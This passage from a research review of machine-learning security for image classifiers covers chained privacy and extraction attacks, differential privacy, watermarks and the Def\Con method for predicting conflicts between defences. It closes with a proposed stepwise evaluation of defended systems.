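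Property inference gave mixed results. Each cell in the table shows how many of 100 models the attack classified correctly, first alone and then with the distances.

| Data | No differential privacy | ε = 50 | ε = 20 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 51 → 60 | 71 → 74 | 73 → 77 | 74 → 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 → 96 | 79 → 67 | 79 → 54 | 89 → 61 |
| Places | 75 → 83 | 89 → 78 | 83 → 79 | 83 → 67 |

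The noise did not stop the basic attack, which did better against the protected models on CelebA and Places. But on CIFAR-10 and Places, adding the distances now made the attack less accurate, probably because the noise made the distances unreliable.

Attribute inference improved with support from property inference in all nine tests, reaching between 74.3% and 88.0%. But in each test the unsupported attack had probably learned to give the same answer every time, as in some of the tests without differential privacy, so little can be concluded from the improvement.

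Stronger privacy guarantees are feasible on simpler tasks. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) trained a Fashion-MNIST model with ε = 1.36, which reduced accuracy only from 90.97% to 86.82%. With that guarantee, a membership attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most about 3.9% of members. No one appears to have tested a full chained attack against models with guarantees this strong.

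### Hardening and watermarks

Adversarial training protects against adversarial examples, the last step of the central sequence, but hardened models often reveal more about which records they were trained on and may be easier to copy. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan also cite evidence that training data is easier to reconstruct from them. A hardened model's gradients follow features that people can recognise, so searches guided by those gradients produce better images. An attacker working from a copy would benefit only if the copy had similar gradients.

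Watermarks help an owner prove that someone else's model is a copy, but they do not stop any of the attacks. In one method, the owner trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern, such as a small white square, then checks whether the suspected copy does the same. In another, the service changes a small share of its answers. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan changed 0.2% of them, or about 100 in 50,000. Copies trained on the answers reproduced all the changed answers on Fashion-MNIST and 78% on UTKFace.

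Watermarking a model can help against a competitor who sells a copy of it. In a chained attack, the copy may never leave the attacker's computer, so the owner has nothing to check. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan suggest that a watermark might also increase the privacy risk, because watermarks resemble poisoning attacks that expose training data, but they did not test this.

### Defences that interfere with each other

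When model owners combine defences, one defence can stop another from working. It can also make an unrelated attack easier, as adversarial training does with membership inference.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan suggest that when a defence against one attack changes a model's vulnerability to another, the cause is usually a change in overfitting or memorisation. They list factors that link these changes to particular defences and attacks. For example, adversarial training widens the difference between a model's behaviour on its training data and on other data. Membership inference exploits that difference, so their method predicts that the attack will become more effective. Differential privacy narrows the difference, so the method predicts that the attack will become less effective. When several factors lead to conflicting predictions, an expert decides which factor matters most.

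The researchers say that the method agrees with most published results, but do not give a success rate. They also tested two new predictions on census data, and both held under some conditions:

- Training a model to treat demographic groups alike made it harder to recover an input from the model's answer. The average error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with ten attributes per person, but there was almost no difference with 20 or 30.
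- Explanations revealed the proportion of women in the training data. With 15 attributes, one attack distinguished 50% from 10% with 81.07% accuracy, but with 35 attributes it did no better than guessing.

Two experiments are too few to show how reliable the predictions are, and the need for expert judgement makes the predictions harder to test fairly. The survey also reports that when an owner removes the most unusual training records and retrains the model, it memorises other records instead, and these become more exposed than before. An owner might easily miss this side effect.

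Duddu, Zhang and Asokan addressed the second problem with a method called Def\Con. A simple existing rule says that two defences are compatible if one acts before training and the other during it, or if they otherwise act at different stages. Def\Con adds two checks:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it may overwrite the first.
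2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes.

As the second check shows, watermarks can fail because many are deliberate backdoors (hidden patterns that trigger a chosen answer), which defences against poisoning remove. The table shows how well the first defence worked alone and after the researchers added the second. It gives the share of marked images that produced the chosen answer for watermarks, and accuracy on altered images for adversarial training.

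| First defence | Second defence | Fashion-MNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark | Retraining the last layers on clean data | 99.91% → 10.18% | 100% → 46.92% |
| Backdoor watermark | Removing parameters linked to backdoors | 99.91% → 71.31% | 100% → 0% |
| Adversarial training | Removing parameters linked to backdoors | 76.59% → 46.00% | 37.38% → 0% |
| Adversarial training | Watermark in the service's answers | 76.59% → 80.43% | 37.38% → 42.00% |

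Def\Con was right about seven of the eight pairs of defences that earlier researchers had tested, and the simple rule was right about four. Averaging the share of correct predictions for compatible pairs with the share for conflicting pairs gives 90% for Def\Con and 40% for the simple rule. Def\Con's design drew on earlier work like this, so the tests of 30 new pairs are better evidence. Def\Con was right about 27 of these, with an average of 81%, compared with 36% for the simple rule. Def\Con's average rose to 86% after different settings resolved one unexpected conflict.

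The method correctly predicted five conflicts among the new pairs, all involving a watermark and a defence against poisoning. It missed the other three, including the loss of robustness in the third row of the table. The method is good at detecting the conflict it was designed around, but there is little evidence that it detects others. The researchers also left out the ten pairs in which both defences change the training process, including adversarial training with differential privacy, which is probably the most relevant pair for an owner worried about chained attacks.

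Compatible defences do not necessarily protect a model well together. Def\Con counts explanations as a defence because they can reveal discrimination, and the tests found them compatible with adversarial training. Yet Quan and colleagues showed that explanations help attackers find adversarial examples and copy models. The compatibility tests measured whether each defence still worked as intended, but not whether getting past one helped an attacker get past the next.

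### Testing the whole system

To measure that, an evaluator can carry out the attacks in order and use the results of each one in the next. The 2026 survey's property inference experiment used a simple version of this approach, comparing shadow models made with and without copying the target. For the central sequence, a fuller test could work as follows:

1. Run each attack alone against the complete system, with every defence switched on, and record how often it succeeds.
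2. Give the evaluator the copy that the extraction attack actually produced, and measure reconstruction again.
3. Give the evaluator the reconstructed images as well, and measure adversarial examples again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the model's real parameters and some real training records, to see what would happen if an earlier attack worked perfectly or a thief took the files.
5. Repeat them with a stand-in trained on public data and with ordinary public images, to see how much help came from the target.

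Evaluators should adapt each attack to the defences and vary the number of queries, the outputs available and the overlap between the attacker's data and the training set. They should also rerun the tests after any change to the defences, because a new layer can weaken an old one.

Testing the links separately also takes fewer attempts than testing complete attacks. If three layers failed together only 0.1% of the time, 1,000 full attempts would produce about one success, too few for a reliable estimate. A few dozen attempts at each later step would reveal failure rates near 50% and 80%. Starting each attempt from a successful earlier attack avoids spending most of the effort on attempts that fail at the first layer.

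Existing software covers parts of this evaluation. Liu and colleagues' CoAT toolkit combines attacks on finished models but leaves out extraction. Waheed and colleagues' Amulet library focuses on how a defence against one risk affects the others. An evaluator would still have to connect extraction to the later attacks.

The comparison in step 5 matters most when the model's owner is deciding what to fix. If the attack works just as well with public images as with reconstructed ones, preventing reconstruction will not make adversarial examples harder to produce, and the owner should strengthen the last layer of defence instead.
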